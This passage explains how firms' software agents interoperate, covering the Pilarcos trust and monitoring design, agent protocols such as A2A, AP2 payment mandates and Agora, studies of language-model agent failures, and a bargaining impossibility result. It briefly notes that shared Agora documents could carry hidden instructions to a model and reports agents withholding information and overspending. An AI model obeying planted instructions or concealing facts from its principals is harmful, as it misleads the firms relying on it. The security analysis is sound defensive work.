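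The eContract then records the model, the firm in each role, the channels, the document formats, the agreed policies and the procedure for breaches. It is also a running program, with operations for changing terms, replacing a partner and reporting a breach. Each firm keeps a copy, and the network management agents keep the copies consistent. Before trading starts, each firm prepares its service and loads the contract's rules into its monitors.

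### Is the deal worth the risk?

Before it accepts a draft, each firm makes a trust decision. The Helsinki group defines trust as the extent to which a firm is willing to take part in a given action with a given partner, considering the risks and incentives. The firm estimates what could happen to four kinds of asset and compares the estimate with what it can tolerate:

- money
- reputation, including its standing with customers
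- control, which covers security, privacy and independence
- fulfilment, or whether the partner does what it agreed to do

A risk estimate gives a probability for each size of effect on an asset, from a major loss to a major gain. In one example from Kutvonen and colleagues, a considerable loss of security has a probability of 0.1, a minor loss 0.3 and no effect 0.6.

The estimates draw on two kinds of reputation. A firm's own experience is reliable, but the firm must take risks to gain it. Reports from other firms are easier to get but may be wrong or dishonest. *Automating Decisions for Inter-Enterprise Collaboration Management* (Kutvonen, Ruohomaa and Metso) says the weight of each source should depend on the number of cases, how clear their outcomes were, and the credibility of whoever reported them.

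Suppose Supplier 1 delivered late in 10% of the manufacturer's past orders and in 4% of the orders that other firms reported. If the manufacturer gives its own experience twice as much weight as theirs, it estimates the risk of late delivery at (2 × 10% + 4%) / 3 = 8%. Its complete assessment might look like this.

| Asset | Possible loss | Estimated risk | Accept up to | Refuse from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
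| Money | The $84,000 deposit | 3% | 5% | 15% |
| Reputation | Complaints from its own customers | 2% | 5% | 20% |
| Control | A leak of its production plans | 1% | 2% | 10% |
| Fulfilment | Late pumps | 8% | 5% | 20% |

Three of the risks are acceptable, but the risk of late pumps falls between the two limits. The network management agent therefore has to pass the decision to a person.

Risk tolerance depends on how important the deal is to the firm. If the manufacturer's factory will stand idle without new pumps, its management might accept an 8% risk of late delivery, even though the supplier's record hasn't changed. The agent could then agree by itself.

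### When a person has to decide

Kutvonen and colleagues propose a cautious rule in which the agent agrees on its own only if the risk to every asset is acceptable, and refuses on its own only if the risk to every asset is unacceptable. A person decides all other cases. An offer with a 90% chance of losing the deposit would still go to a person if the other three risks were low, so a firm with many offers to consider might want its agent to refuse more readily.

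The firm's metapolicies, its rules about which decisions an agent may make, can also send a case to a person. Kutvonen and colleagues distinguish four kinds:

- **Strategy.** An agent might handle orders for standard pumps but not a proposal to enter a new market.
- **Automated tools.** The firm may not trust an outside converter enough to let an agent rely on its figures.
- **Quality of information.** The reputation reports may come from sources that the firm can't assess.
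- **Privacy.** A request that would reveal a classified document goes to a person even if the contract otherwise allows it.

The person then needs enough information to judge the case. Kaur, Ruohomaa and Kutvonen, in *User Interface for Trust Decision Making in Inter-Enterprise Collaborations*, treat this as a separate design problem because people need somewhat different information than the automated system does.

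### Why the checks continue after the contract starts

A collaboration that passes every check at the start can still go wrong later. The supplier's description of its service may be out of date, its software may break, or the supplier may give priority to another customer's contract. In Pilarcos, a firm's own policies can also override everything it has agreed with its partners. Kutvonen and colleagues therefore don't try to prove in advance that a collaboration will behave correctly. They consider a complete proof impossible because policies keep changing.

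There is a monitor at each end of the channel. When the sales agent sends a dispatch notice, the supplier's monitor checks it before it leaves the firm, and the manufacturer's monitor checks it again before it reaches the purchasing agent. The check on outgoing messages protects a firm from its own mistakes, such as sending a confidential document to a partner.

A monitor can detect messages that come from a firm outside the contract, arrive at the wrong stage or contain forbidden content, and it can detect when a required message is missing. Its rules can also cover the state of the whole deal. In an example from Kutvonen and colleagues, a warehouse may ship only after the bank has received the payment.

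Monitors can work in three modes. A passive monitor only records what happens, an active one also reports problems, and a proactive one blocks a faulty message before it does harm. Blocking gives the most protection but slows traffic the most, so the designers recommend it only for carefully chosen rules.

Each firm has to do its own monitoring, partly because the partners may be subject to different laws. Kutvonen notes in *Reflective federation of enterprises in open service ecosystem* that firms from different jurisdictions can all follow their local rules and still conflict with one another. The supplier's monitor may therefore accept a message that the manufacturer's monitor flags as a breach.

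The main limitation is that monitors can check only messages, not the pumps themselves. If the supplier sends a dispatch notice while the pumps are still in the warehouse, the notice can pass every check. The manufacturer's monitor can detect a problem only when a later message, such as the carrier's pickup report, fails to arrive.

### When the pumps don't arrive

Suppose the 11th passes without a delivery notice. The manufacturer's monitor reports the missing message to its network management agent, which decides whether to ignore it, deal with it locally or treat it as a breach. If the agent treats it as a breach, it tells the coordinator what happened and which firm it considers responsible.

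In the 2005 prototype, the accused firm could admit or deny the breach. If the supplier admits the breach, the compensation in the contract applies, such as the penalty of $1,500 a day, and the collaboration continues. If the supplier denies it, people have to settle the matter and may replace the supplier or end the collaboration.

In the population example, the chances of recovery depend on the earlier search. Manufacturer 1 could replace a failed carrier with either of two others, but no other supplier meets all three constraints. To replace Supplier 1, somebody would have to register a converter between calendar and working days, or Manufacturer 1 would have to change how it counts days, so that Supplier 2 would qualify.

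A business network model also has to specify how the partners can recover. Some collaborations can continue after losing a member, some must first compensate those affected, and others have to end. A change of members starts a new "epoch", a period in which the roles and services stay fixed. The partners have to synchronise their systems before the new epoch begins.

A collaboration normally ends when the contract expires or the firms have completed the agreed number of rounds, such as twelve monthly orders. A serious breach can end it earlier. In either case, the partners report their experience, and other firms use these reports in their own trust decisions.

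Pilarcos depends heavily on the threat of a bad reputation to make firms keep their word. Kutvonen draws on research about human cooperation, according to which large groups can sustain rules if members also punish those who fail to report misbehaviour. It's less clear that this would work among firms, because a subcontractor that wants to hide its distrust of a large vendor would probably also hesitate to report the vendor's breaches. Pilarcos also needs stable identities, since a supplier could otherwise escape a bad record by registering under a new name.

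### What the group built and measured

The most detailed performance figures come from an early prototype described in Kutvonen's *Services, contracts, policies and eCommunities*. The prototype's test application was a tourist information service that sold hotel bookings and handled payments. It ran on seven workstations in a closed laboratory network.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Finding one group of partners | 22 milliseconds on average, or 52 with the transfer of request and result |
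| Setting up a collaboration | Under 40 milliseconds |
| Ending a collaboration | About 20 milliseconds |
| More offers in the database | No significant effect with up to 2,550 offers |
| Few offers that fit | Slower and less predictable, but tolerable when 5% fit |
| More roles in the model | Time rose in proportion; up to ten roles seemed practical |

The number of offers had little effect on search time because the populator stops once it has found as many groups as the firm requested. It may not have compared all 2,550 offers. Searches took almost ten times as long when the offers were in a separate database.

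These figures are good evidence that the search is fast enough for a purchase that takes ten days, but they provide little evidence about the rest of the design. Kutvonen wanted further tests on a real network with longer delays, and immature software platforms had limited the tests of larger loads.

The early prototypes also lacked important parts of the three-level check. In 2005, people still made most of the contract decisions. A 2008 account lists matching by semantic concepts as future work, and the reputation system was still being developed. By 2014, the group had built prototypes of the main parts and a formal model of the overall architecture. In the 2012 overview of Pilarcos, Kutvonen mentions simulations of trust management but gives no results.

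There is no comparable evidence of commercial use. The University of Helsinki's *Web-Pilarcos* page lists the telecommunications company Elisa and the software company SysOpen as project partners, but describes tests with prototypes. Kutvonen's 2014 review of the group's work calls the main parts research prototypes and names no firm that traded through them. None of these accounts gives figures to show whether Pilarcos reduced late deliveries, disputes or the cost of finding partners.

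In 2007 the designers considered the populator useful for checking interoperability rather than for starting contracts with strangers, because firms had little reason to trust unknown providers and the markets had no framework contracts. A year later they wrote that firms were generally not ready to let agents make business decisions.

### Choosing the partners first

Two European research projects of the 2000s, ECOLEAD and CrossWork, took the steps in a different order. According to Kutvonen, a coordinator selects the partners, who then negotiate their roles and design a process around what each can do. ECOLEAD draws its partners from a "breeding environment", a standing group of firms that prepare to work together and already trust each other.

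For the pump order, the manufacturer would call in a supplier and a carrier from its group, and the three would work out the steps together. They would settle much of the trust question before designing anything. While talking, they might also find a difference that no service type covers, such as whether the pumps come with motors.

Kutvonen objects that the firms have to repeat the design work for each collaboration. In Pilarcos, experts design a business network model once and many groups can use it. This saves work only if enough groups use the model. For example, if a shared model takes 60 days to design and check, and a process for one group takes five, more than 12 groups have to use the shared model. It can also suit a particular group poorly, because its designers didn't know the firms that would use it.

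Kutvonen's 2014 review describes breeding environments as tools for catching new business opportunities, while Pilarcos is meant for reacting quickly to routine ones. This division seems fair, though these papers report no test of the two approaches on the same task. An order for 500 standard pumps is routine enough for a published model. If the manufacturer and the supplier wanted to develop a new kind of pump together, they would probably find no suitable model and would have to design the process themselves.

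## Which levels do today's protocols cover, and can language models supply the rest?

Pilarcos was meant to check all three levels, but it remained a research prototype. Most protocols that firms are now adopting were built to connect agents whose decisions and messages come from a large language model. A2A, for example, can carry the order for 500 pumps but leaves the two firms to settle what the order's fields mean. This matters less if the models can work out the meaning themselves.

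### Eighteen protocols and nine criteria

*Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu et al., 2026) compares 18 agent protocols on three layers modelled on human conversation. The communication layer carries a message, the syntactic layer gives it a form that both sides can parse, and the semantic layer is supposed to ensure that both sides understand it the same way. The paper's example is a request to book a flight to Springfield. A human travel agent would ask which Springfield the customer means, but software can receive and parse the request correctly and still book the wrong flight.

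Each layer has three criteria. On each, a protocol gets a tick for explicit support, a triangle for partial or implementation-dependent support, and a cross for little or none. Yuan and colleagues judged mainly from official specifications and stated aims, not from running software. They describe the result as an interpretive summary, not a ranking. The ticks in their table add up as follows.

| Layer | Criterion | What the protocol provides | Explicit support, out of 18 |
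|---|---|---|---|
| Communication | Transport | A defined way to carry messages | 13 |
| Communication | Streaming | Results in pieces, as they become ready | 4 |
| Communication | Security | Protection of messages and identities | 10 |
| Syntactic | Schema | Defined fields and types | About 12 |
| Syntactic | Lifecycle | The stages of a task or session | 6 |
| Syntactic | Errors | Standard reports of what went wrong | 5 |
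| Semantic | Clarification | A way to resolve an unclear request | 3 |
| Semantic | Context | Shared background across messages | 8 |
| Semantic | Verification | Checks that a result fits the request | About 4 |

In the survey's table, ticks fill half of the cells for the communication layer, a bit over two fifths for the syntactic layer and a bit over a quarter for the semantic layer. The semantic layer has the least support, but the table doesn't really justify the survey's conclusion that current protocols "excel" at the other two, since more protocols explicitly support shared context than streaming, lifecycles or error handling.

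Clarification has the fewest ticks, with one each for PXP, A2A and Agora. But PXP structures a dialogue between a person and a language model, not between two firms' agents. The tick for A2A also conflicts with an early section of the survey, which says that A2A doesn't specify how agents should negotiate meaning. A2A does have a task state in which the sales agent can ask for more input, so the agent could use it to ask what "10 days" means. But nothing in the protocol helps the agent notice that the phrase has two readings.

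The counts also depend on which protocols are included. A firm choosing a protocol for trade could ignore CrowdES, which gets a cross on every criterion, including transport, and another entry that is a mathematical model of how robots agree on a coordinate system.

### How much of the "semantic" layer is about meaning?

The eight protocols with a tick for context provide it in quite different ways. Cisco's Agent Connect Protocol keeps the messages of one job together in a "thread", even when several agents work on it. The Agent Network Protocol (ANP) can link the terms in an agent's description to public vocabularies such as schema.org, which serve as a lighter form of shared ontology. A thread would preserve the words "10 days" without settling which days they mean. A link to a published definition could settle it, if a precise one exists and both firms use it.

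The Helsinki group would call much of the survey's semantic layer pragmatic rather than semantic, because it concerns what partners may do and what they owe. For the AgentUnion protocol, this layer includes authorisation, paid services and limits on use. For Coral, it includes contracts, reputation and payments held in escrow until the work is done. The verification criterion covers whether a policy permits a step as well as whether a result is correct.

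A protocol can therefore look fairly strong on the survey's semantic layer because it handles contracts and payments well, even if two agents using it disagree about whether a pump comes with a motor. The nine criteria also leave out whether a partner is able and willing to do the work, so the table doesn't show how many protocols cover the pragmatic level.

Yuan and colleagues say these gaps create technical debt, which is work that designers save now and users have to do later. For example, if the supplier's software changes customer numbers from numerals to text, no transport error occurs. The receiving language model may guess what the odd value means and carry on, which makes the original fault harder to find. Yuan and colleagues also criticise protocols that report every failure with a general error code, because a partner can't tell a policy refusal from a breakdown. A2A's "rejected"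 state already distinguishes the two, although the sales agent doesn't have to give its reason.

The survey ends by recommending the A2A protocol for delegating work between organisations, ANP or LMOS where terms need a linked meaning, Agora for recurring exchanges, and AITP for payments between firms. A monthly order for pumps fits all four descriptions. If the firms combined four protocols, they would have to build and maintain the adapters between them, which the survey lists as a form of debt.

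### Two proposals for filling the gap

*The Syntactic-Semantic Internet* (Tatipamula, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a second set of layers alongside the present internet. Each message would travel in a "semantic envelope" that states its intent, its context, the constraints on interpreting it and the expected consequences of acting on it. Registries would list what each agent is competent to interpret, and the network would route messages partly on that basis. An agent that lacked enough context would ask for clarification, renegotiate the context or decline to act.

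The envelope would help with the forecast that the supplier mistook for an order, because the manufacturer could state its intent as "planning only". It would help less with "10 days", because the envelope's contents are also written in some vocabulary, and the two firms could still interpret "delivery within 10 days of order" differently. At some point the agents need terms they already share. Tatipamula and colleagues acknowledge that aligning and re-establishing meaning is still an engineering challenge. Their paper presents a concept for an architecture, so it is better evidence of what designers think is missing than of what would work.

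Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-OSI*, divide communication between agents into six layers: connection, messaging, identity, payment, evidence that the work was done, and "semantic interoperability". They acknowledge that the top layer standardises only forms that a machine can check, and that deeper agreement on meaning is an open research problem. Their main contribution is to the payment layer.

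In Agent-OSI, a service can answer a request with HTTP status code 402, "Payment Required", and a signed quote. The quote gives the price, the payee, an expiry time and a single-use number. The client pays and returns a receipt tied to that quote and that request, so it can't use the same receipt for another job. The service then does the work and attaches evidence, such as a signed log. An escrow account, if one is used, releases the money when the evidence meets the agreed condition.

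Xu and colleagues built a prototype in which one agent pays another to generate an image. Settlement cost about 51% less per session when the agents kept negotiation and delivery off the blockchain than when they put more of the exchange on it. Generating the image took longer than confirming the payment. These results are useful for services that software delivers, where a signed log can record that a program produced the image. A supplier of physical goods, such as 500 pumps, would need evidence from outside the system, such as the carrier's delivery note, because the log can't show that the goods arrived.

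### What a payment mandate lets an agent do

Payment protocols have gone further at the pragmatic level than general agent protocols, perhaps because a wrong payment has an immediate cost. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), Andrew Shikiar, head of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, says that when an agent starts a transaction, the other side needs to know who is behind it and how to confirm that.

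The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025 and has since given to the FIDO Alliance, uses signed digital records called mandates to state what an agent may buy or pay. According to the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, a checkout mandate goes to the seller and covers the goods, while a payment mandate goes to the firms that handle the money. Either can be open, listing conditions for a future purchase, or closed, referring to one final basket.

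AP2 is designed for shoppers and initially for card payments, so buying one pump illustrates it better than buying 500. Suppose a pump breaks down, and the manufacturer's maintenance manager wants the purchasing agent to buy a replacement overnight for at most $450. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the purchase would go roughly as follows.

1. The purchasing agent drafts two open mandates. One permits the purchase of one pump of a certain model, and the other permits a payment of up to $450 from the company's card. Both include the agent's public key, so another agent can't use them.
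2. A "trusted surface" shows the manager these conditions. This is a screen that ordinary code controls, never a language model. The manager confirms their identity and signs.
3. The agent finds the pump for $420. The supplier signs the basket, which signals that it will fulfil the order.
4. The agent computes a hash of the signed basket, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the goods or the price. It puts the hash into a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate and signs both.
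5. The firm that provides the payment details, such as a digital wallet, compares the open and closed payment mandates. Since $420 is within the limit, it releases details for this purchase.
6. The supplier checks the hash against the basket it signed, and the basket against the manager's conditions. Its payment processor takes the money, and the agent receives signed receipts for the checkout and the payment.

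If the price had been $470, the purchase would have failed at step 5, even if the agent had good reasons to exceed the limit. AP2 requires all these checks to run in deterministic code, which always gives the same result for the same input. It also treats a language-model agent as a potential attacker.

The mandate mainly covers policy, since it proves what the manager permitted and makes the limit effective outside the manufacturer. It also covers part of a commitment, because the supplier's signature on the basket is evidence of what it undertook to deliver, and the mandates and receipts together form a record for any dispute. But the specification leaves dispute handling to others and doesn't define a penalty for late delivery. It also mostly leaves out capability. A supplier that is unsure whether it can meet the request can insist that the manager confirm the purchase in person, but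 the supplier's signature doesn't prove that it has the pump in stock.

Mandates don't address meaning either, because AP2 doesn't define the contents of the basket. If the manager wanted a pump with a motor and the supplier sells motors separately, a basket that lists "one pump, $420" can pass every check. The manager would then receive a pump without a motor, and the mandates would be strong evidence that the manager had agreed to buy it.

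AP2 also has a weak safeguard against using one open mandate for two purchases. The specification forbids the agent to present another open mandate until it has received a rejection for the previous one, so the safeguard relies on the same agent that the specification treats as a potential attacker. The wallet might detect a second payment, but two suppliers that each see only their own basket couldn't. The current specification also doesn't cover passing a mandate from one agent to another, so a purchasing agent that uses a specialist agent to find the pump can't yet delegate its authority in a standard way.

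Firms also have to agree to use mandates. Under the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which covers catalogues and checkouts, mandates apply only if both the business and the buyer's platform declare support. The platform signs a checkout that already contains the business's signature, so neither party can change the terms afterwards without invalidating a signature.

Several other payment schemes have appeared. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that EMVCo, the body behind the standards for chip cards, is developing its own way to share what a consumer has authorised. McConvey's *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (2026) reports that the three companies are working to make their protocols interoperable. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) advises merchants not to wait for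 a single winner, because there probably won't be one. A supplier may therefore have to check several kinds of mandate, each stating the same $450 limit in a different form.

### Why language models might not need formal definitions

If protocols leave meaning to the agents, there is a good argument that capable agents may be enough. A language model has been trained on a great deal of text about pumps, casings and delivery dates, so it starts with roughly the same concepts as another model trained on similar text. When those concepts aren't sufficient, it can query its partner in ordinary language. If the partner's messages take a different form, it can translate them or write a program that does. The firms then don't have to spend months on an ontology that may be out of date by the time they finish it.

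Older agents could do none of this unless a programmer had prepared them for the particular case. Almost any current language model would classify an industrial pump as a pump without the bridging statements that a reasoner needs. Language models also improved ontology matching in some of the tests described earlier.

The objection is that agents can share rough concepts and still interpret a message differently without detecting the difference. Both models can distinguish calendar days from working days, but that doesn't establish which the purchasing agent meant, and the sales agent will ask only if it detects the ambiguity. The type of message can also be unclear. The sales agent may interpret the purchasing agent's "We would be glad to take 500 at $420" as an order, a counter-offer or an expression of interest. FIPA's message labels at least required the sender to specify the type of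 message.

A model's errors may also be harder to notice than those in a fixed mapping. A mistake in a fixed mapping recurs in every order that uses the term, so somebody will probably find it. If a model interprets "10 days" afresh each month and is right 98% of the time, the chance that it gets all 12 orders in a year right is 0.98¹², or about 78%. When one delivery is late, the firm has reason to think the system works, because the other 11 orders were correct.

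Finding the cause afterwards is hard. In a rule-based agent, an engineer can look up the line that counts working days, but for a language-model agent the engineer needs to know which version of the model was running, what instructions it had and what else was in the conversation. Even then, the model may give a different answer when asked again. The manufacturer can't inspect the supplier's model at all. Singh and Wooldridge objected to standards that rely on an agent's beliefs for the same reason. AP2's designers evidently shared this concern where money is involved, since they let a language model choose the goods but not check the mandate.

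### Do agents ask when they need to?

In a study of failures in teams of language-model agents, *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), expert annotators analysed 150 records of agents at work and sorted the failures into 14 types. Agreement between annotators was high (a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect). A language model then applied the same scheme to over 1,600 records from seven agent frameworks. About a third of the failures were problems between agents, such as failing to ask for clarification, withholding information and ignoring what another agent had said.

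In one reported example, a supervising agent tells another to log in with an email address as the username. The second agent reads in the documentation that the username is a phone number, but it doesn't report this and tries the wrong login. This happened even though both agents could write good English and had a channel for questions.

Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) measured a related weakness with HiddenBench, a set of 65 tasks in which each agent in a group knows something the others don't, and the group must pool this information to find the right answer. In a version about buying pumps, all the agents might know that Supplier A is cheapest, while only one knows that A's pumps come without motors and only one other knows that A has no truck available. If the agents discuss only what they all know, they choose A.

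Across 15 models, groups of agents with the information divided among them chose correctly 30.1% of the time, while a single agent with all the information did so 80.7% of the time. The models could therefore solve most of the tasks, but usually failed when they had to get the facts from each other. According to Li and colleagues, the agents didn't consider what others might know but hadn't mentioned, and they settled too early on the evidence they had in common. Different prompts and longer discussions didn't remove the problem.

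Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and current models are much more capable, so the percentages probably don't describe agents in use today. But HiddenBench found that a model's individual reasoning ability didn't reliably predict how well a group of its copies would do, so the weakness may not disappear as models improve. The agents in these tests also had a common goal, whereas two firms have additional reasons to withhold information. A supplier, for example, might prefer not to mention that another firm's order comes first.

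A pump order is easier than these tests in another respect. The agents in HiddenBench had to realise for themselves that something was missing. A manufacturer already knows the usual sources of trouble, so it can instruct its agent to ask every time which days count, whether the price includes motors and which units apply, instead of relying on the agent to notice an ambiguity. This works for misunderstandings that somebody has thought of, much as a Pilarcos service type did.

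PXP may help catch some of the others. As Yuan and colleagues describe it, each message contains a prediction, an explanation and one of five tags. After the opening message, the tag shows whether the sender ratifies, refutes or rejects the previous message, or revises its own view. Suppose the manufacturer orders pumps on Monday the 1st for delivery in three days. Both agents predict Thursday the 4th, so they seem to agree. Comparing their explanations reveals that the sales agent counted working days and the purchasing agent counted calendar days. The difference doesn't affect this order, but it would lead them to expect different delivery dates for a ten-day order. A language model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer, so this check is useful but doesn't prove that the agents understand each other.

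### When the agents have different owners

In negotiation, agents can understand every message and still serve their owners badly. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested language models as buyers' and sellers' agents bargaining over the price of consumer purchases. Different models got significantly different deals for their owners, so a firm with a weaker model would tend to pay more. Some agents also overspent or accepted unreasonable deals.

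Overspending is a pragmatic failure in the Helsinki sense, because the buyer's agent interpreted the offer correctly but broke its owner's policy. A payment mandate could prevent this. If the agent accepted a price of $470 for the replacement pump, the wallet would block the payment because it exceeds the mandate's limit. The mandate would not stop the agent from paying $445 for a pump that the supplier would have sold for $400, since $445 is within the limit.

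In 2025, Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft tested agents in a larger setting, Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market in which customers' agents look for businesses, exchange messages with the businesses' agents and pay for an order. With ideal search, the best models came close to the best possible outcome for customers, but results became much worse as the market grew. All the models also strongly favoured the first proposal they received, so replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as making a better offer.

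In the pump order, Supplier B could therefore lose to a worse supplier whose agent answered a few seconds earlier. The contract net reduces that risk because the purchasing agent compares bids only after the deadline. If ordinary code makes the comparison, the order of arrival has no effect. Neither experiment used real firms or real money, but a protocol or a fixed rule can partly correct the faults they revealed, even without a better model.

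### Agora: agree in words, then write it down

Agora, a protocol from 2024, introduced a compromise between free conversation and fixed formats. *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models* (Marro, La Malfa et al., 2024) starts from a conflict between three aims: communication between agents should be able to cover any topic, be efficient, and take little human effort to set up. Natural language is flexible but requires a model call for each message. A fixed format is efficient but needs programmers to set it up, and it covers only what they planned for.

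Agora lets agents choose how to communicate based on how often they make a given kind of request. For rare requests, they use natural language. If the same kind of request keeps coming, they negotiate a protocol document, a plain-text description of the messages and what the fields mean. Each agent can then have its language model write a routine, a small program that handles those messages without the model. If a routine fails, the agents go back to natural language.

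The document's identifier is its hash, so no central body has to assign names. An agent sends the hash with each message and says where to find the document. A receiver that doesn't have the document can download it and check that the hash matches. Agents that have never dealt with each other can reuse a document that others negotiated.

In a first demonstration, a tour-booking agent regularly asks a weather agent for forecasts. After a few rounds of negotiation, they agree that a request consists of a place and a date, and that the reply gives the temperature in degrees Celsius, the rainfall in millimetres and one of four words for the weather. Agreeing on this format and writing the routines cost 4.3 cents, while an exchange in natural language costs 2 cents on average. If running the routines costs almost nothing, the agreement pays for itself by the third exchange.

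In the second demonstration, 100 agents running on three language models handled 1,000 requests. Of the agents, 85 were assistants and 15 were services such as restaurants and taxis. The model calls cost $36.23 when the agents used only natural language and $7.67 when they used Agora. Chains of agreements also formed without a central plan. A restaurant's agent asked a delivery service for a driver, and the delivery service asked a traffic agent about the roads, although each knew only its immediate partners.

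This is good evidence that language models can negotiate formats and that using those formats saves money. It is weaker evidence of understanding, because the comparison measured cost, not how many of the 1,000 requests were handled correctly. One team also ran all the agents, so none had a reason to mislead another or to insist on a format that suited its owner.

The saving on model calls hardly matters to firms. Suppose one person at each firm spends an hour reading a protocol document for pump orders, at a total cost of $100. If the document saves 2 cents an exchange, the firms would need 5,000 orders to recover that, which would take more than 400 years at one order a month. But a single delivery of 500 pumps without motors would cost far more than $100. The document benefits the firms because it turns a private interpretation into a text that people on both sides can read and keep with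 the contract.

The hash proves that both agents have the same text, but they can still interpret it differently. If the document says "delivery time in days", the manufacturer's model can write a routine that counts calendar days while the supplier's writes one that counts working days. The misunderstanding then persists because no language model processes the orders any more. Agora's fallback doesn't help, because neither routine fails. The firms can guard against this by including test cases in the document. One test case could state that an order placed on Monday the 1st with a delivery time of 10 days is due on Thursday the 11th. Each firm would run its routine on the test cases before using it for real orders.

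Researchers have taken up Agora more visibly than firms have. Yuan and colleagues credit only Agora and PXP with meeting all three of their semantic criteria. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026) analyses Agora alongside MCP, A2A and ANP, which suggests that security researchers take the design seriously. Because agents share protocol documents without a central authority, a stranger could publish one with hidden instructions to the language model that turns it into code, and the hash would still match. LMOS includes a layer similar to Agora, in which agents negotiate which protocol to use.

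A2A has far more industry support, and firms could combine the two ideas by negotiating a document and then sending the order as structured data in an A2A message. They would have to decide when agents may agree on a document without human approval. That could be reasonable for a weather forecast, but for orders of $210,000, a person at each firm should probably approve the document first, and again whenever its hash changes.

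## Is agreement on all three levels enough for good coordination?

Suppose people at both firms have approved one format for pump orders, both agents interpret every field the same way, and neither firm has a policy against the sale. The agents then interoperate on all three levels, but the firms may still miss a good deal or handle the delivery badly.

How much a firm has to test depends on how the levels are related. If each level required the one below it, a firm could test the pragmatic level alone, because success there would show that the other two also worked.

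### Do the levels stack?

An ordinary order from a manufacturer suggests that each level depends on the one before it. A sales agent can't interpret a file it can't parse, and if it misunderstands the order, it may agree to something the manufacturer didn't ask for. Asuncion and van Sinderen describe a similar progression in *Pragmatic Interoperability* (2010). Applications have to agree on the format, meaning and sequence of messages, and researchers argue that they also need a shared understanding of how the data will be used. This supports adding a pragmatic level, but it doesn't establish that firms must agree on what the data means before they agree on how to use it.

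Agents can sometimes learn what a term means from how it is used. Suppose the manufacturer orders "500 pumps, 10 days" under a framework contract that charges the supplier a penalty from the 11th calendar day. The order doesn't specify which days count, but the contract shows that they are calendar days, because a penalty for late delivery makes no sense before the delivery is due. The agents learn the meaning from what they owe each other, much as the customer in the Italian bar learned words from what the rules of the task allowed the waiter to ask next.

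A partner can also be able and willing when the lower levels fail. A supplier with 500 pumps in stock and no rule against the sale can fill the order even if its software rejects the file, because its staff can take the order by telephone. A completed electronic exchange needs all three levels, but each can be present or absent independently of the others.

If the meaning of a message is the commitments it creates, the boundary between semantic and pragmatic interoperability largely disappears. Understanding "accept" then means knowing that the supplier now owes 500 pumps and the manufacturer owes a deposit. But the supplier can know this and still have no pumps, or have an owner who has decided not to ship them. Defining meaning by commitments therefore covers pragmatic interoperability in the sense that a message is used as intended, but it leaves the Helsinki questions of capability and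 policy separate.

Defenders of the levels can reply that a classification of faults doesn't need independent categories, because an engineer still benefits from knowing whether to call a programmer, a buyer or a manager. But since the levels depend on each other, after repairing a fault at one level, firms have reason to check the others again. Suppose the supplier needs 12 calendar days to fill the order and accepts a deadline of "10 days" because it takes that to mean working days, which gives it 14. When the firms agree on calendar days, they fix the misunderstanding but discover that the supplier can't deliver in time.

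### A deal that both firms wanted and missed

Even with every fault repaired, two firms can fail to make a deal that would benefit both. Suppose a pump is worth $460 to the manufacturer and costs the supplier $440. Any price in between would leave both better off, and at $450 they would share a gain of $10,000 on 500 pumps. But each firm knows only its own figure and has a reason to misstate it, since the manufacturer wants a lower price and the supplier a higher one.

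Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that under fairly general conditions no bargaining procedure avoids this problem. They asked for a procedure with four properties:

- The parties trade whenever the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost.
- Each party does best by reporting its figure honestly if the other does.
- No party expects to lose by taking part.
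- Nobody outside the deal subsidises it.

No procedure has all four. Letting parties exaggerate wouldn't help, because a mediator could always ask for the true figures, apply the exaggeration for them and reach the same outcome.

The standard example shows how much is lost. In it, the buyer's value v and the seller's cost c are independent, and each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the pumps, 0 could stand for $400 and 1 for $500.

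1. A buyer with a high value can pretend to have a slightly lower one. To keep it honest, the procedure must let its expected gain rise with its value, at a rate equal to its chance of trading. Let T be 1 if the parties trade and 0 if they don't, and let E stand for the average over all cases. The buyer's expected gain then comes to at least E[(1 − v)T]. By the same reasoning, the seller's comes to at least E[cT].
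2. Trade creates a total gain of E[(v − c)T], which has to cover both amounts. So E[(v − c)T] ≥ E[(1 − v + c)T], which means that the average gap between value and cost, over the deals that go through, must be at least 1/2.
3. If the parties traded whenever v exceeded c, the average gap would be only 1/3. The procedure has to give up some deals, and it loses least by giving up those with the smallest gaps. If it requires a gap of at least g, the average rises to g + (1 − g)/3, which reaches 1/2 when g = 1/4.
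4. A gap of size x has probability density 1 − x, so the expected gain is the integral of x(1 − x) from g to 1, or 1/6 − g²/2 + g³/3. This is 1/6 when g = 0 and 9/64 when g = 1/4. The best feasible procedure therefore captures (9/64)/(1/6) = 27/32 of the possible gains, or about 84%.

For the pumps, a gap of 1/4 is $25. The manufacturer and the supplier are only $20 apart, so they miss the deal.

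A simple procedure achieves this best result. Both sides name a price at the same time, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the average of the two. In the equilibrium that Myerson and Satterthwaite cite, a manufacturer with a value of $460 bids about $448, and a supplier with a cost of $440 asks about $452. The firms do not trade, even though both agents can parse and understand these figures and the firms' real limits are compatible. The same difficulty applies to the coordinator in Pilarcos, which needs the firms to state their limits honestly in order to pick terms that both firms' policies allow.

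The parties trade in 9/32 of all cases, although trade would be worthwhile in half. They miss about 44% of the worthwhile deals but only 16% of the gains, because the missed deals are the least valuable. The loss can be larger with other distributions of values and costs. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) proved in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* that the best feasible procedure always secures at least half the possible gains if the value and the cost are independent, and that no higher guarantee is possible.

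### Which assumptions matter?

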